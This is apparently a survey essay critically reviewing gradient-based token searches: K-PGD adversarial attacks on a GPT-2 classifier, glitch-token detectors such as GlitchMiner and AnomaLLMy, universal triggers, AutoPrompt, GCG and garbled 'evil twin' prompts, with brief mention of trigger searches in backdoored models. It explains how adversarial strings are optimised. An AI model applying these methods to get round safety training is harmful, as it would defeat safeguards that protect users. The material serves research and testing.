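The number of multiplications only roughly predicts running time. A program that compares u with each token in a slow loop could well spend most of its time on projection, but the simplest remedy would be to compute all the comparisons as one matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do efficiently. A clustered search has to collect rows from scattered parts of the embedding matrix, so it may save less time than the reduction in comparisons suggests. Timing the gradient and the projection separately would show which takes longer,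 but *K-PGD* reports only one time for both.

If computing the gradient takes longer than the projection, it is the better step to speed up. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one but still chooses the final token by its true loss, so the prediction doesn't have to be exact.

*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) found that the nearest real tokens are often too far from an optimised embedding to preserve its effect. K-PGD doesn't solve this more basic problem, because at best it finds the same nearest token sooner.

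### A bound on the error

The main theoretical contribution of *K-PGD* is a way to limit how much worse the chosen token can be than the best one, without checking the clusters the search skipped.

Let c be a cluster's centroid and R its radius, the distance from c to the farthest token in the cluster. For any token e in the cluster,

û · e = û · c + û · (e − c)

Since û has length 1 and e − c has length at most R, the last term lies between −R and R, so every token's score is within R of the centroid's score.

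Write s = û · c for a cluster's centroid score. No token in a skipped cluster can score more than s + R, and the best token in a searched cluster must score at least s − R. The error is then at most

ε = max(0, max over skipped clusters of (s + R) − max over searched clusters of (s − R))

If ε = 0, the search has certainly found the best token.

Suppose the searched cluster has a centroid score of 0.45 and the best skipped cluster has 0.30. If both radii are 0.05, the best token in the searched cluster scores at least 0.40 and no skipped token scores above 0.35, so the result is exact. If both radii are 0.9, the bound allows a skipped token to score as high as 1.20 and the best searched token to score as low as −0.45, so ε = 1.65. This bound is almost uninformative, because scores of length-1 vectors lie between −1 and 1 and can never differ by more than 2.

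The bound guarantees an exact result only if the two centroid scores differ by at least the sum of the radii, which is a demanding condition. A token at distance R from its centroid has a cosine similarity to it of 1 − R²/2, so a radius of 0.05 requires every token in the cluster to have a similarity of at least 0.9988, and a radius of 0.9 requires at least 0.595. Because R depends on the farthest token, a single token at a right angle to the centroid raises it to 1.41. *K-PGD* reports neither the radii of its clusters nor the values of ε during its experiments, so it's unclear whether the bound was useful in practice.

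Two simple changes tighten the bound. By the time the program has chosen a token, it has computed that token's score, so the bound can use the score itself instead of an estimate from the centroid. The bound can also use the fact that no score exceeds 1. In the four-token example, where K-PGD picked B instead of D, the published formula gives ε ≈ 0.70, although the true difference is 0.0025. With both changes, the bound is 0.004.

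The same idea can make the search exact. The program can search clusters in descending order of their limits, s + R, rather than searching a fixed number of them. It stops when the best token found so far scores at least as high as the next cluster's limit. This search takes longer when the radii are large. If they are all 0.9 and the best token scores 0.5, the program must search every cluster with a centroid score above −0.4, which is probably nearly all of them.

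### What convergence means here

*K-PGD* uses the error bound to prove that the search converges. For embeddings of length 1, ‖e − u‖² = 1 + ‖u‖² − 2u · e. If the chosen token's score is ε too low, its squared distance from u is therefore 2‖u‖ε too large. The quantity that PGD minimises contains the squared distance divided by 2η, where η is the step size, so the error in that quantity is at most

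δ = ‖u‖ε / η

The theorem also assumes that the gradient changes smoothly. Let β be a number such that moving the input by a distance d never changes the gradient by more than βd. If η < 1/β, then after T rounds

min ‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖² ≤ 2η / (1 − ηβ) × ((L₀ − L*) / T + δ̄)

where the minimum is over the rounds so far, L₀ is the starting loss, L* is the lowest possible loss and δ̄ is the average of δ. The first term in the brackets shrinks as the search goes on. The second doesn't, so it sets a floor.

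The left-hand side is the squared length of the shortest move, so it doesn't measure the loss or whether the classifier's prediction changed. Very short moves usually mean that the gradient is close to zero when a search can move freely, but they may only mean that the search has stalled when it is restricted to separate tokens. For example, a search that never leaves its starting token satisfies the theorem after one round.

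The floor can also be too high to be informative. Substituting the formula for δ gives a floor of 2‖u‖ε / (1 − ηβ). If ‖u‖ = 1, ηβ = 0.5 and ε = 1.65, the floor is 6.6, but two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the squared length of a move cannot exceed 4 anyway. Guaranteeing a squared length below 0.1 in this case would require ε to be under 0.025. Another theorem gives the number of rounds needed to reach moves of a chosen length, but only for lengths above the floor.

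The theorem may not apply to the experiments. *K-PGD* scales its steps by 2, 5, 8 or 10 and doesn't estimate β for GPT-2, so the steps may be too large.

Always adding the current token to the shortlist would give the algorithm a stronger guarantee and take one more comparison. The shortlist may otherwise leave that token out, which can force the search to move to a worse one. If it were included, the search would move only when the estimated change in the loss plus the distance penalty is at most zero. With η < 1/β, the loss could then never rise, however large the clusters' radii, although the search could still stall.

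### The results on GPT-2

The experiments compare K-PGD with plain PGD in ten random trials for each value of K. The table gives the share of searches that changed GPT-2's answer, the share of tokens they replaced and the time per iteration, with plain PGD first in each pair.

| K | Success, PGD / K-PGD | Tokens changed, PGD / K-PGD | Seconds, PGD / K-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61.5% / 85.5% | 7.8% / 18.2% | 0.145 / 0.070 |
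| 11 | 62.0% / 86.5% | 8.6% / 18.4% | 0.705 / 0.110 |
| 12 | 66.0% / 85.0% | 11.5% / 16.6% | 0.669 / 0.100 |
| 13 | 72.0% / 88.0% | 17.5% / 16.2% | 0.108 / 0.227 |
| 14 | 66.5% / 89.0% | 11.7% / 15.8% | 0.093 / 0.094 |
| 15 | 81.5% / 91.5% | 22.3% / 14.7% | 0.690 / 0.536 |
| 16 | 84.0% / 93.5% | 21.9% / 15.4% | 0.177 / 0.750 |
| 17 | 89.0% / 93.5% | 22.9% / 16.4% | 0.490 / 0.102 |
| 18 | 90.5% / 94.0% | 21.3% / 15.4% | 0.374 / 0.354 |
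| 19 | 91.0% / 96.5% | 21.0% / 15.5% | 0.260 / 0.562 |
| 20 | 93.0% / 96.5% | 18.9% / 14.0% | 1.135 / 1.109 |

K-PGD succeeds more often in every row but takes longer in four of the eleven, though the difference at K = 14 is negligible. The average time over all rows falls from 0.44 to 0.36 seconds, or by about 17%. *K-PGD* attributes the uneven savings to the overhead of managing clusters.

The times for plain PGD cast doubt on the whole comparison. Plain PGD uses no clusters, so K shouldn't affect it. Yet its time rises from 0.145 seconds at K = 10 to 0.705 at K = 11, a difference of about nine of the reported standard deviations, and has fallen to 0.093 by K = 14. Something other than the number of clusters must have varied between the rows, such as how busy the computer was. K-PGD's largest speed-up, a factor of 6.7 at K = 12, is mostly due to plain PGD being slow in that row. K-PGD took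 0.100 seconds there, slightly longer than plain PGD took at K = 14.

Plain PGD's success rate also rises with K, from 61.5% to 93.0%. This may be because K also set the maximum number of iterations in the experiments, since the pseudocode uses K for both that and the number of clusters. Plain PGD would then have had 10 attempts to find a misleading text in the first row and 20 in the last, which would explain why it succeeds more often and generally changes more tokens at higher K. The number of iterations might also affect the times, because one of the paper's plots gives them per text, not per iteration.

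It is also surprising that an approximate projection does better than an exact one. Errors in the projection may have pushed the search off tokens where plain PGD had stalled. K-PGD changes more tokens than plain PGD at K = 10, 11, 12 and 14, and more than twice as many at K = 10. But in the other seven rows, it changes fewer tokens and still succeeds more often. The two methods may also have started from different points, since *K-PGD* credits its results to "clustering-based initialization", which its published algorithm doesn't contain.

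The plain PGD baseline may be weak. It follows the method of Sadrizadeh and colleagues, whose own search succeeded on about 98% of the Yelp reviews that GPT-2 had labelled correctly. Their search keeps a list of earlier sentences to guard against stalling and cycling, but K-PGD's pseudocode leaves this list out. If the baseline also lacks the list, adding it might close much of the gap with K-PGD.

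Other details make the results hard to interpret. The paper first lists its datasets as Yelp, IMDB film reviews and SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. It then describes tests on 1,000 texts each from Yelp, AG News and IMDB, but mentions SNLI again in its discussion. The table doesn't report results separately for each dataset.

The number of searches is also uncertain. All 22 success rates are multiples of 0.5%, which would be expected if each came from 200 searches but unlikely if each came from thousands. With 200 searches per method, the gain at K = 10 would still be clear, but the gain at K = 20 would be only about 1.6 standard errors, so chance could explain it.

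*K-PGD* also reports the average cosine similarity between original and changed embeddings, which rises from 0.423 to 0.487 at K = 10. These figures cannot be averages over all tokens, because plain PGD left 92.2% of the tokens unchanged in that row. Unchanged tokens have a similarity of 1, so the average would be at least 0.84. The paper may have averaged over only the replaced tokens.

### Using K-PGD to find anomalous tokens

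A search can change a classifier's answer with ordinary words, so K-PGD's success rates don't show whether it finds anomalous tokens. *K-PGD* doesn't list the replacement tokens or test whether GPT-2 can repeat them.

Rescaling the embeddings also discards their length, which Land and Bartolo use as their main sign of an under-trained token in models with separate input and output matrices.

Rescaling can also break up groups of under-trained tokens. Suppose two of them have embeddings (0.01, 0.02) and (0.02, −0.01). They are only 0.03 apart, but they point at right angles, so rescaling moves them 1.41 apart. In hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. If the directions of untrained embeddings come mostly from their random starting values, rescaling would scatter a compact group near zero across many clusters.

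This would harm the search too. An untrained token almost at a right angle to its centroid gives the whole cluster a radius of about 1.4, which makes the error bound useless for that cluster. The search can also easily miss the token, because the centroid depends mostly on the other tokens in the cluster. Even if û points roughly towards the untrained token, its cluster may not make the shortlist.

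The problem is probably smaller in GPT-2, which uses the same matrix for input and output. Training pushes the embeddings of absent tokens in a similar direction, and rescaling preserves direction. Spherical k-means might even group these tokens into a few clusters. Testing them one by one would then be simpler than reaching them by gradient steps.

For models with separate matrices, ordinary k-means on the original embeddings seems a better choice. It also allows an error bound, since no token in a cluster with centroid c and radius R can be closer to u than ‖u − c‖ − R. A compact group of short embeddings, such as GPT-J's odd tokens near the overall centroid, would have a small radius and therefore a tight bound.

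A proper test of K-PGD for this purpose needs a model with known anomalous tokens. OLMo v1.7 is a good candidate because Land and Bartolo have already scanned its whole vocabulary with their strict repetition test. The experiment could run three searches from the same starting tokens, with the same loss:

- PGD with exact Euclidean projection onto the original embeddings
- PGD with exact cosine projection
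- K-PGD with several different random clusterings

Comparing the two exact searches would show what is lost by ignoring vector length, and comparing exact cosine projection with K-PGD would show what is lost by skipping clusters. The main result should be the number of different tokens that each search finds and the strict test confirms, for the same amount of computing. The experiment should also time the projection separately.

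The baseline for all three searches is Land and Bartolo's ranking, which found 175 anomalous tokens by testing 993 candidates. A gradient step takes about as much computing as running two prompts, so testing every candidate with one prompt takes as much computing as about 500 steps. To match the ranking with the same amount of computing, K-PGD would have to reach a new anomalous token in more than a third of its steps, with no computing left to confirm them.

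## Ranking tokens by the uncertainty they cause

GlitchMiner also uses gradients to move between token embeddings, but Wu and colleagues designed it to find anomalous tokens and counted how many it found. They hypothesize that a model's predictions become uncertain when it has to repeat a token it has barely learned. GlitchMiner therefore looks for tokens that make the model's next prediction as uncertain as possible, then tests whether the model can repeat them.

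### Measuring uncertainty

GlitchMiner puts each token t into its main repetition template to form a prompt h(t). The model gives every vocabulary entry v a probability p(v | h(t)) of coming next. The entropy of these probabilities is

H(t) = −Σᵥ p(v | h(t)) log p(v | h(t))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 if one entry has all the probability and 0.69 if two entries have half each. In Llama-3.1-8B, with its 128,256 entries, it can't exceed log 128,256 ≈ 11.76.

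Measuring the entropy of a token t takes one run of the model, which also shows whether t is the most probable next token. Measuring every token's entropy would therefore amount to a full scan with one prompt. GlitchMiner can save work only by using a gradient to estimate the entropy of tokens it hasn't run through the model.

### One round of the search

The program first removes special, undecodable and unreachable tokens. It starts from the token with the shortest embedding, which becomes the first pivot c, and then works in rounds:

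1. Find the K = 32 untested tokens with embeddings nearest to the pivot's.
2. Compute the gradient of the entropy at the pivot, ∇H(c), and estimate each neighbour's entropy as Ĥ(t) = H(c) + ∇H(c) · (eₜ − e_c).
3. Test the B = 8 tokens with the highest estimates, and record those that fail all three repetition templates as anomalous.
4. Make the token with the highest measured entropy among those eight the new pivot.

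The program tests each token only once, so it needs 250 rounds to get through 2,000 candidates.

Here is one round with made-up numbers, using K = 4 and B = 2 to keep it short. The pivot's embedding is (0.2, 0.1), its entropy is 1.5 and the gradient there is (2, −1).

| Neighbour | Embedding | Difference from pivot | Estimated entropy | Measured entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0.3, 0.1) | (0.1, 0) | 1.7 | 2.1 |
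| Q | (0.3, 0) | (0.1, −0.1) | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| R | (0.1, −0.1) | (−0.1, −0.2) | 1.5 | not run |
| S | (0.2, 0.3) | (0, 0.2) | 1.3 | not run |

The estimate for Q is 1.5 + 2 × 0.1 + (−1) × (−0.1) = 1.8. The program tests P and Q, which have the highest estimates. If P fails all three templates and Q passes, the program records P as anomalous. It also makes P the next pivot because P has the higher measured entropy, and it would do so even if P had passed. R and S remain available for later rounds.

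Searching only near neighbours keeps the estimates realistic. A distant token at (5, −2) would get an estimate of 1.5 + 9.6 + 2.1 = 13.2, more than the highest entropy Llama-3.1-8B can have. A search over the whole vocabulary would rank that token first.

### Results on ten models

Wu and colleagues compared GlitchMiner with GlitchHunter and with Land and Bartolo's ranking by embeddings, which they call Magikarp. They report Detected@N, the number of confirmed anomalous tokens among a method's first N candidates. Each cell gives Detected@1000, then Detected@2000.

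| Model | GlitchHunter | Magikarp | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 / 56 | 664 / 935 | 568 / 1,164 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 61 / 126 | 100 / 186 | 319 / 532 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75 / 180 | 1,000 / 1,893 | 1,000 / 1,839 |
| Qwen2-7B | 96 / 191 | 999 / 1,842 | 1,000 / 1,847 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 23 / 35 | 678 / 984 | 744 / 1,019 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29 / 45 | 623 / 983 | 775 / 1,089 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 20 / 44 | 393 / 496 | 396 / 516 |
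| Phi-3-mini | 26 / 55 | 398 / 489 | 404 / 517 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 6 / 19 | 110 / 130 | 219 / 302 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 48 / 79 | 574 / 918 | 695 / 976 |
| Average | 40.9 / 83.0 | 553.9 / 885.6 | 612.0 / 980.1 |

GlitchMiner finds 10.7% more anomalous tokens than Magikarp in 2,000 candidates, but three models (Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) account for 747 of the 945 extra tokens. On the other seven models together, GlitchMiner finds only 2.6% more.

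The gain is largest on Llama-2-7B-chat, where GlitchMiner finds nearly three times as many tokens. Wu and colleagues attribute this to less obvious candidates that a ranking by embedding length misses. One of the model's anomalous tokens is "Mediabestanden", Dutch for "media files". When asked to repeat it, the model outputs "hello world". A foreign word like this may have occurred often enough in training to have an embedding of ordinary length.

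Magikarp finds more anomalous tokens than GlitchMiner in two of the comparisons. On Llama-3.1-8B, it leads by 664 to 568 after 1,000 candidates, but it finds only 271 in the next 1,000, while GlitchMiner finds 596. On Qwen2.5-7B, the first 1,000 candidates from both methods are all anomalous, and Magikarp leads by 1,893 to 1,839 after 2,000. The two Qwen models have so many anomalous tokens that 2,000 candidates are too few to separate the methods.

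The Magikarp baseline may also be weaker than it should be on some models. Wu and colleagues describe it as a ranking by embedding length, but Land and Bartolo use direction for models with a shared input and output matrix, such as Gemma 2. If Wu and colleagues used length for those models too, their comparison understates how well Land and Bartolo's method works.

GlitchMiner also needs more computation for the same number of candidates. If one gradient takes about as much work as two prompts, its 250 gradients take as much as 500 prompts. Magikarp could use those prompts to test another 167 to 300 candidates, depending on how many templates each one needs. On average, about a third of Magikarp's second thousand candidates were anomalous, and at that rate it would find another 55 to 100 anomalous tokens, at least half of the average gap of 94.5. The true number is probably lower, since the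 rate tends to fall later in the list. The extra tokens would not close the gap for Llama-2-7B-chat, which is 346.

### Why GlitchHunter does so badly

GlitchHunter found 1,494 anomalous tokens in Llama-2-7B-chat when Li and colleagues tested it, but 126 in Wu and colleagues' comparison.

Part of the difference comes from the definition of a glitch token, since Wu and colleagues don't use the spelling and length tasks. If GlitchHunter flags a token that the model repeats correctly but misspells, that is a correct detection in the first experiment but a false alarm in the second.

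Detected@N also suits GlitchHunter poorly, because the score is higher when a method puts its best candidates first, and GlitchHunter outputs a set of surviving clusters without ranking the tokens. On average, GlitchHunter found 40.9 tokens in its first thousand candidates and 42.1 in the second thousand. A useful ranking would have found more in the first thousand, so the order was probably close to arbitrary.

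A third experiment suggests that GlitchHunter's original results may also be hard to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues ran GlitchHunter with its default settings on five models and measured a recall of 26.52%. The runs took 29% as long as their exhaustive search. Testing a random 29% of the vocabulary would have taken about as long and found about 29% of the anomalous tokens, so GlitchHunter had no clear advantage over chance in this experiment.

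Zhang and colleagues' own method, GlitchProber, achieved a recall of 64.47%. It tests a random 10% of the vocabulary on a repetition prompt and records the model's internal values in certain layers (19 to 28 in Llama-2-7B-chat). It compresses these records to 75 numbers per token and trains a classifier to distinguish the tokens that failed from the rest. It then runs the remaining tokens through the model, classifies each one from the internal values it produces, and tests the suspicious ones.

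GlitchProber took about 5% as long as the exhaustive search, but that search gave the model three tasks per token and let it write out its answers. A scan that checks only the next token would be a harder baseline to beat. GlitchProber already runs the model once on every token. If the prompt included the start of the answer, that same run would show whether the model repeats the token, and no classifier would be needed to predict it.

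Wu and colleagues left GlitchProber out of their comparison because, unlike the other methods, it learns from labelled examples. Someone choosing a method would still want to know how many anomalous tokens each one finds with the same amount of computing, and GlitchProber's total could include the computing used for labelling.

### Which parts of GlitchMiner matter

Wu and colleagues varied four parts of the search:

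- **Local search.** When the program searched the whole vocabulary instead of the pivot's neighbours, it found far fewer anomalous tokens.
- **Neighbourhood size.** Detected@1000 generally fell as K increased.
- **Batch size.** Results changed little with B, and the search still worked when it tested one token per round.
- **Starting token.** On most models, three random starting tokens gave results close to those from the token with the shortest embedding.

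The last result suggests that the search can reach regions with many anomalous tokens even when it starts elsewhere in the vocabulary. This is useful because the usual starting token is itself a likely anomaly, so a search that depended on it would have owed much of its success to the same signal that Magikarp uses.

Wu and colleagues attribute the first two results to the estimates becoming less accurate with distance. Another possible explanation is that anomalous tokens often have similar embeddings, so a program that tests the nearest neighbours of a known anomalous token should find more of them even without a gradient. A larger K makes the program look beyond those neighbours and gives the gradient more influence over which tokens it tests. The results got worse, as one would expect if closeness contributed more than the gradient to finding anomalous tokens.

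Running the same search without the gradient could separate these explanations. One version would test the eight nearest untested tokens in each round and still move to the one with the highest measured entropy. Another would test eight of the 32 neighbours at random. If GlitchMiner clearly beat both, the gradient would explain its advantage. The four reported ablations don't include this comparison.

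### Confident mistakes

Entropy does not depend on which token is correct. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 97% has the same entropy as one that gives a wrong token 97%, if the remaining 3% is split the same way.

| Probabilities for the next token | Entropy | Repetition test |
|---|---|---|
| Right token 97%, three wrong ones 1% each | 0.17 | passes |
| One wrong token 97%, right token 1%, two more wrong ones 1% each | 0.17 | fails |
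| Right token 40%, six wrong ones 10% each | 1.75 | passes |
| Five wrong tokens 20% each | 1.61 | fails |

GlitchMiner would rank the third token above all the others, although the model repeats it correctly. It would rank the second token no higher than an ordinary one. GlitchMiner can still find a token like the second if the gradient-based estimate of its entropy is too high, or if too few of the pivot's neighbours have higher estimates.

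Models probably make some mistakes confidently. ChatGPT consistently answered "182" for " TheNitromeFan", which would be unlikely if it had been undecided between several answers. Li and colleagues classify 27.25% of Llama-2-7B-chat's repetition failures as spelling mistakes, and the larger Llama-2-13B-chat repeats the German word "wurden" as "werden", another common form of the same verb. A model that mistakes one word for a more familiar one may well be confident. However, these categories describe the text of the answers, so they don't show how much probability the model gave them.

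In support of their hypothesis, Wu and colleagues report that anomalous tokens have a much higher average entropy than normal tokens in every model they tested. This justifies using entropy as a rough guide, but the average could be high even if a large minority of anomalous tokens had low entropy. For example, if 80% had an entropy of 3 and the other 20% had 0.17, the average would still be 2.43. The comparison would also be biased if the anomalous tokens came from GlitchMiner's own search, which selects for high entropy.

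A full scan could show how serious the problem is. The tester would record each token's entropy and whether the model passed, then count the failures with entropy in the normal range. The same runs give the probability of the right token, whose negative logarithm clearly separates the first row of the table (0.03) from the second (4.61). This measure can't simply replace entropy in GlitchMiner, because each neighbour has a different right answer, so estimating it for 32 neighbours would take 32 gradients instead of one.

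### From Detected@N to recall

GlitchMiner's Detected@2000 of 532 on Llama-2-7B-chat means that 26.6% of its candidates were anomalous. It doesn't show the search's recall, which depends on the total number G of anomalous tokens in the vocabulary:

recall = Detected@N / G

If G were 600, the recall would be 89%. If G were 2,500, it would be 21%.

The total number of anomalous tokens, G, also determines how well random testing would do. In a vocabulary of V tokens, N random candidates contain on average N × G / V anomalous ones. Wu and colleagues report neither G nor a random baseline, so it's unclear how much better than chance GlitchHunter's candidates were, or how close GlitchMiner came to finding all the anomalous tokens.

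Estimates of the number of anomalous tokens in Mistral-7B differ about tenfold. GlitchHunter found 19 among 2,000 candidates. If those candidates were no better than random, the vocabulary of roughly 32,000 tokens contains about 300 anomalous ones, and GlitchMiner's 302 would be nearly all of them. Tang and colleagues found 3,058 tokens that an earlier version of the model failed to repeat. With that total, GlitchMiner's recall would be about 10%, and random testing would find about 191 anomalous tokens in 2,000, far more than GlitchHunter did. That total is probably too high for Wu and colleagues' stricter rule, because Tang and colleagues used a single repetition prompt.

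A full scan with the same three templates and the same filter would supply G. It would give the random baseline without further runs and show how recall grows as each method works down its list. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, it would show where GlitchMiner overtakes Magikarp. The scan has to use the same definition of failure as the search. In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang and colleagues say that GlitchQuiz surpasses existing detection methods, but it also defines failure more broadly, so detecting more tokens wouldn't by itself show that it searches better.

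### Models without open weights

GlitchMiner needs the model's gradients, and Wu and colleagues leave closed models to future work. Closed models have anomalous tokens too. For example, Tang and colleagues cite user reports about GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

Waligóra (2024), in *AnomaLLMy*, scanned the roughly 100,000 tokens of GPT-4's vocabulary through OpenAI's API. He instructed GPT-4 to repeat each message exactly, sent each token as a separate message and asked for a single token in reply. At the time, the API returned the five most probable tokens with their probabilities.

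GPT-4 was usually very sure of its answer. The top token had an average probability of 97.85%, and the average entropy of the top five was 0.067. Waligóra flagged a token for a second test if it met any of three conditions:

- The entropy of the top five was above 1.0.
- All tokens outside the top five had a combined probability above 10%.
- The top two probabilities were less than 50 percentage points apart.

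The second condition catches cases that the first can miss, because an entropy based on five tokens leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. If 10% of the probability were spread evenly over 100,000 other tokens, they would add about 1.4 to the full entropy.

The scan flagged 1,621 tokens. Waligóra asked GPT-4 to repeat each one ten times at temperature 1, where the model picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. He ignored differences in spaces and capital letters when checking the answers. He called an anomaly major if most of the answers were wrong and minor if only some were. He found 413 major and 65 minor anomalies. The scan cost $19.00 and the repetition test cost $5.39. Together they took about 20 hours, mostly because OpenAI limits how fast users can send requests.

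The other 1,143 flagged tokens were false positives. For many of them, GPT-4 divided its probability between versions of the same word, such as "Close" after a tab, "Close" after a space and "close" after a tab. GlitchMiner's search could have the same problem, since such tokens have high entropy.

Ten attempts are too few to catch rare mistakes reliably. If GPT-4 gets a token wrong 5% of the time, all ten answers will be right with 60% probability. The boundary between minor anomalies and false positives is therefore uncertain, but the count of major anomalies should be more stable.

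AnomaLLMy also misses confident mistakes. Waligóra retested only the low-confidence tokens, which would not include a token that GPT-4 consistently replaced with the same wrong word. Checking for such mistakes would have taken almost no extra work, because the first scan returned GPT-4's most probable answer for every token, and a program could have compared each answer with the start of the string it sent. Li and colleagues found 1,827 tokens on which both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 failed at least one of their three tasks, nearly four times Waligóra's 478. Much of the difference may come from the spelling and length tasks, so the two counts don't show how many anomalies AnomaLLMy missed.

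For some tokens, including "JSGlobalScope", the API returned no probabilities. Entropy is undefined for an empty result, so a scan needs a separate rule for these tokens.

Access to probabilities still varies between providers. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that OpenAI and DeepSeek return the 20 most probable tokens, which would give a better estimate of the entropy than Waligóra's five. According to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), some commercial APIs return no probabilities, so researchers have to estimate them by sampling many answers.

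However, a basic repetition test needs only the text of the reply, not probabilities. It checks whether the model repeated the string, so it catches confident mistakes as well as uncertain ones. The three GlitchQuiz tasks also score only the text, so a tester could run them through any API. Running all three on a vocabulary as large as GPT-4's would take about 300,000 queries, and the replies would be longer and therefore more expensive than Waligóra's single tokens.

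## Searching for combinations of tokens

At 100 queries per second, scanning Llama-3.1-8B's 128,256 tokens with a single prompt takes about 21 minutes. At that speed, testing all 128,256² ≈ 16.4 billion ordered pairs would take more than five years, and testing all of the approximately 2.1 × 10¹⁵ ordered triples would take almost 670,000 years.

Gradients are therefore more useful for combinations than for single tokens. Nobody can scan every combination, so a gradient search has to outperform a simpler search, such as one that tries random changes, rather than a full scan.

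### Changing one token at a time

Suppose the goal is to find three tokens that make a classifier label positive film reviews as negative when they stand in front of the review. The standard search works as follows:

1. Start with a string such as "the the the" and put it in front of a batch of positive reviews.
2. Compute the loss, which is −log p(negative) averaged over the batch, and its gradient for each of the three embeddings.
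3. Choose a position and rank every possible replacement token by HotFlip's estimate of how it would change the loss. Keep the k replacements with the lowest values.
4. Run the classifier on the batch with each of these k replacements and measure the real loss.
5. Keep the best replacement if it lowers the loss, then move to another position and repeat.

Averaging over a batch favours strings that work on many reviews. Step 4 uses most of the computation, and with k = 100 the gradient uses only about 2% of the computation in each round. Running the same loop with random shortlists would show how much the gradient helps.

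The loop can miss tokens that lower the loss only in combination. Suppose "the the" has a loss of 1.0, changing either token alone raises it to 1.1, and changing both lowers it to 0.2. The loop rejects both single changes, so it never reaches the better pair. Restarting from other strings, keeping several strings at once, or changing two positions together can help.

A search may also return a token sequence that no text produces. With the earlier toy tokenizer, it could return the separate tokens "l", "o" and "w", but typing those letters together produces the single token "low". zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes a search on models with 671 billion parameters that avoided this problem. The search excluded the roughly 2% of tokens that don't decode well on their own, and it decoded and re-encoded every candidate sequence to check that it stayed the same.

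### Universal triggers and AutoPrompt

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) popularized this kind of search in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They looked for strings that push a model towards a chosen answer on any input from a dataset. One target was a film-review classifier that reads whole words and has 86.4% accuracy. They banned sentiment words, since the search could otherwise have made a review look negative by adding insults.

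The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Putting these words in front of positive reviews lowered the classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. For negative reviews, "comedy comedy blutarsky" lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer strings lowered accuracy more. On positive reviews, one word reduced it to 46% and ten words reduced it to 13%. Fiennes is an actor's surname and Blutarsky is a film character's, so the classifier may have learned misleading associations from a few reviews.

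Testing more of the top-ranked replacements greatly improved the results, which suggests that the gradient's first choice is often not the best. Wallace and colleagues also tried PGD with Euclidean projection and found that it converged more slowly than ranking replacements, but they give no figures. Different random starts ended with similar losses, so several strings work about equally well.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used almost the same loop to help BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that fill in a blank in a text. The program adds a few tokens and a blank after each film review, then determines the sentiment from the words the model predicts for the blank. The best string of added tokens for RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". The table gives accuracy on these reviews.

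| Model | Hand-written prompt | AutoPrompt | Model trained further on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2% | 82.3% | 93.5% |
| RoBERTa | 85.2% | 91.4% | 96.7% |

Shin and colleagues guarded against overfitting by ranking replacements on one batch, testing them on another, choosing the final prompt on a third set and reporting accuracy on a fourth. However, their comparison with the hand-written prompt is uneven. They tried only one hand-written prompt ("this movie was"), with one answer word per label, but tried many settings for AutoPrompt and allowed it up to five answer words per label. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra answer words rather than the added string.

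Most later studies use Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which researchers developed to test safety-trained models. As Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) explain in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, GCG shortlists replacement tokens for every position, tests a random sample from all the shortlists and makes the single best change. AutoPrompt differs from GCG in that it chooses the position before looking for a replacement token.

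### Garbled prompts that act like ordinary ones

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, used GCG to find garbled prompts that have nearly the same effect as readable ones. They had the chat model Vicuna-7B write 100 answers to an ordinary prompt p\*, then searched for another prompt p that makes those answers as probable as possible. They measured the remaining difference as

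d(p\*, p) = (1/n) Σᵢ [log P(dᵢ | p\*) − log P(dᵢ | p)]

where d₁ to dₙ are answers to the original prompt. This estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two prompts produce answers with the same probabilities.

For the prompt "Describe the star formation process.", the search found a string that begins "Produ bund" and ends "cation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. Melamed and colleagues also used GPT-4 to reconstruct the prompt from the same 100 answers. It produced "What leads to the creation of new stars?", with a divergence of 16.3. The garbled string's effect is therefore closer to that of the original prompt than the effect of GPT-4's readable question is.

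The gradient search did this well only when it started from GPT-4's guess. Over 100 prompts, GCG came closer to the original than GPT-4's guess 54% of the time from an arbitrary start, and 92% of the time when it started from the guess. Readable fragments such as "of stars" may be left over from the guess.

### Rare tokens and unusual activations

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, examined optimised prompts in 17 open models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters. They searched for garbled versions of 1,200 prompts per model and kept those with a divergence of at most 10, which left between 532 and 1,156 per model. To avoid interpreting word fragments, they also trained a small model on simple children's stories with a vocabulary of 46,137 whole words. One optimised prompt for this model begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles" and stands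 in for a sentence about Tom playing in the grass.

The training text was available for the story model and for Pythia-1.4B. For both models, the optimised prompts contained more of the tokens that are rare in that text than the original prompts did. Token frequencies were also more even in the optimised prompts. Normalised entropy, which equals 1 when every token in a set occurs equally often, was 0.90 for the story model's optimised prompts and 0.71 for its original prompts. For Pythia, the values were 0.93 and 0.80.

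Melamed and colleagues suggest that rare tokens may be under-trained and give the search a stronger signal. A simpler explanation may be that most entries in a vocabulary are rare, so a search that ignores frequency will select many rare tokens even if they have no advantage. Comparing the optimised prompts with strings of random tokens would show whether the search selects rare tokens more often than chance, but the frequency analysis doesn't include this comparison.

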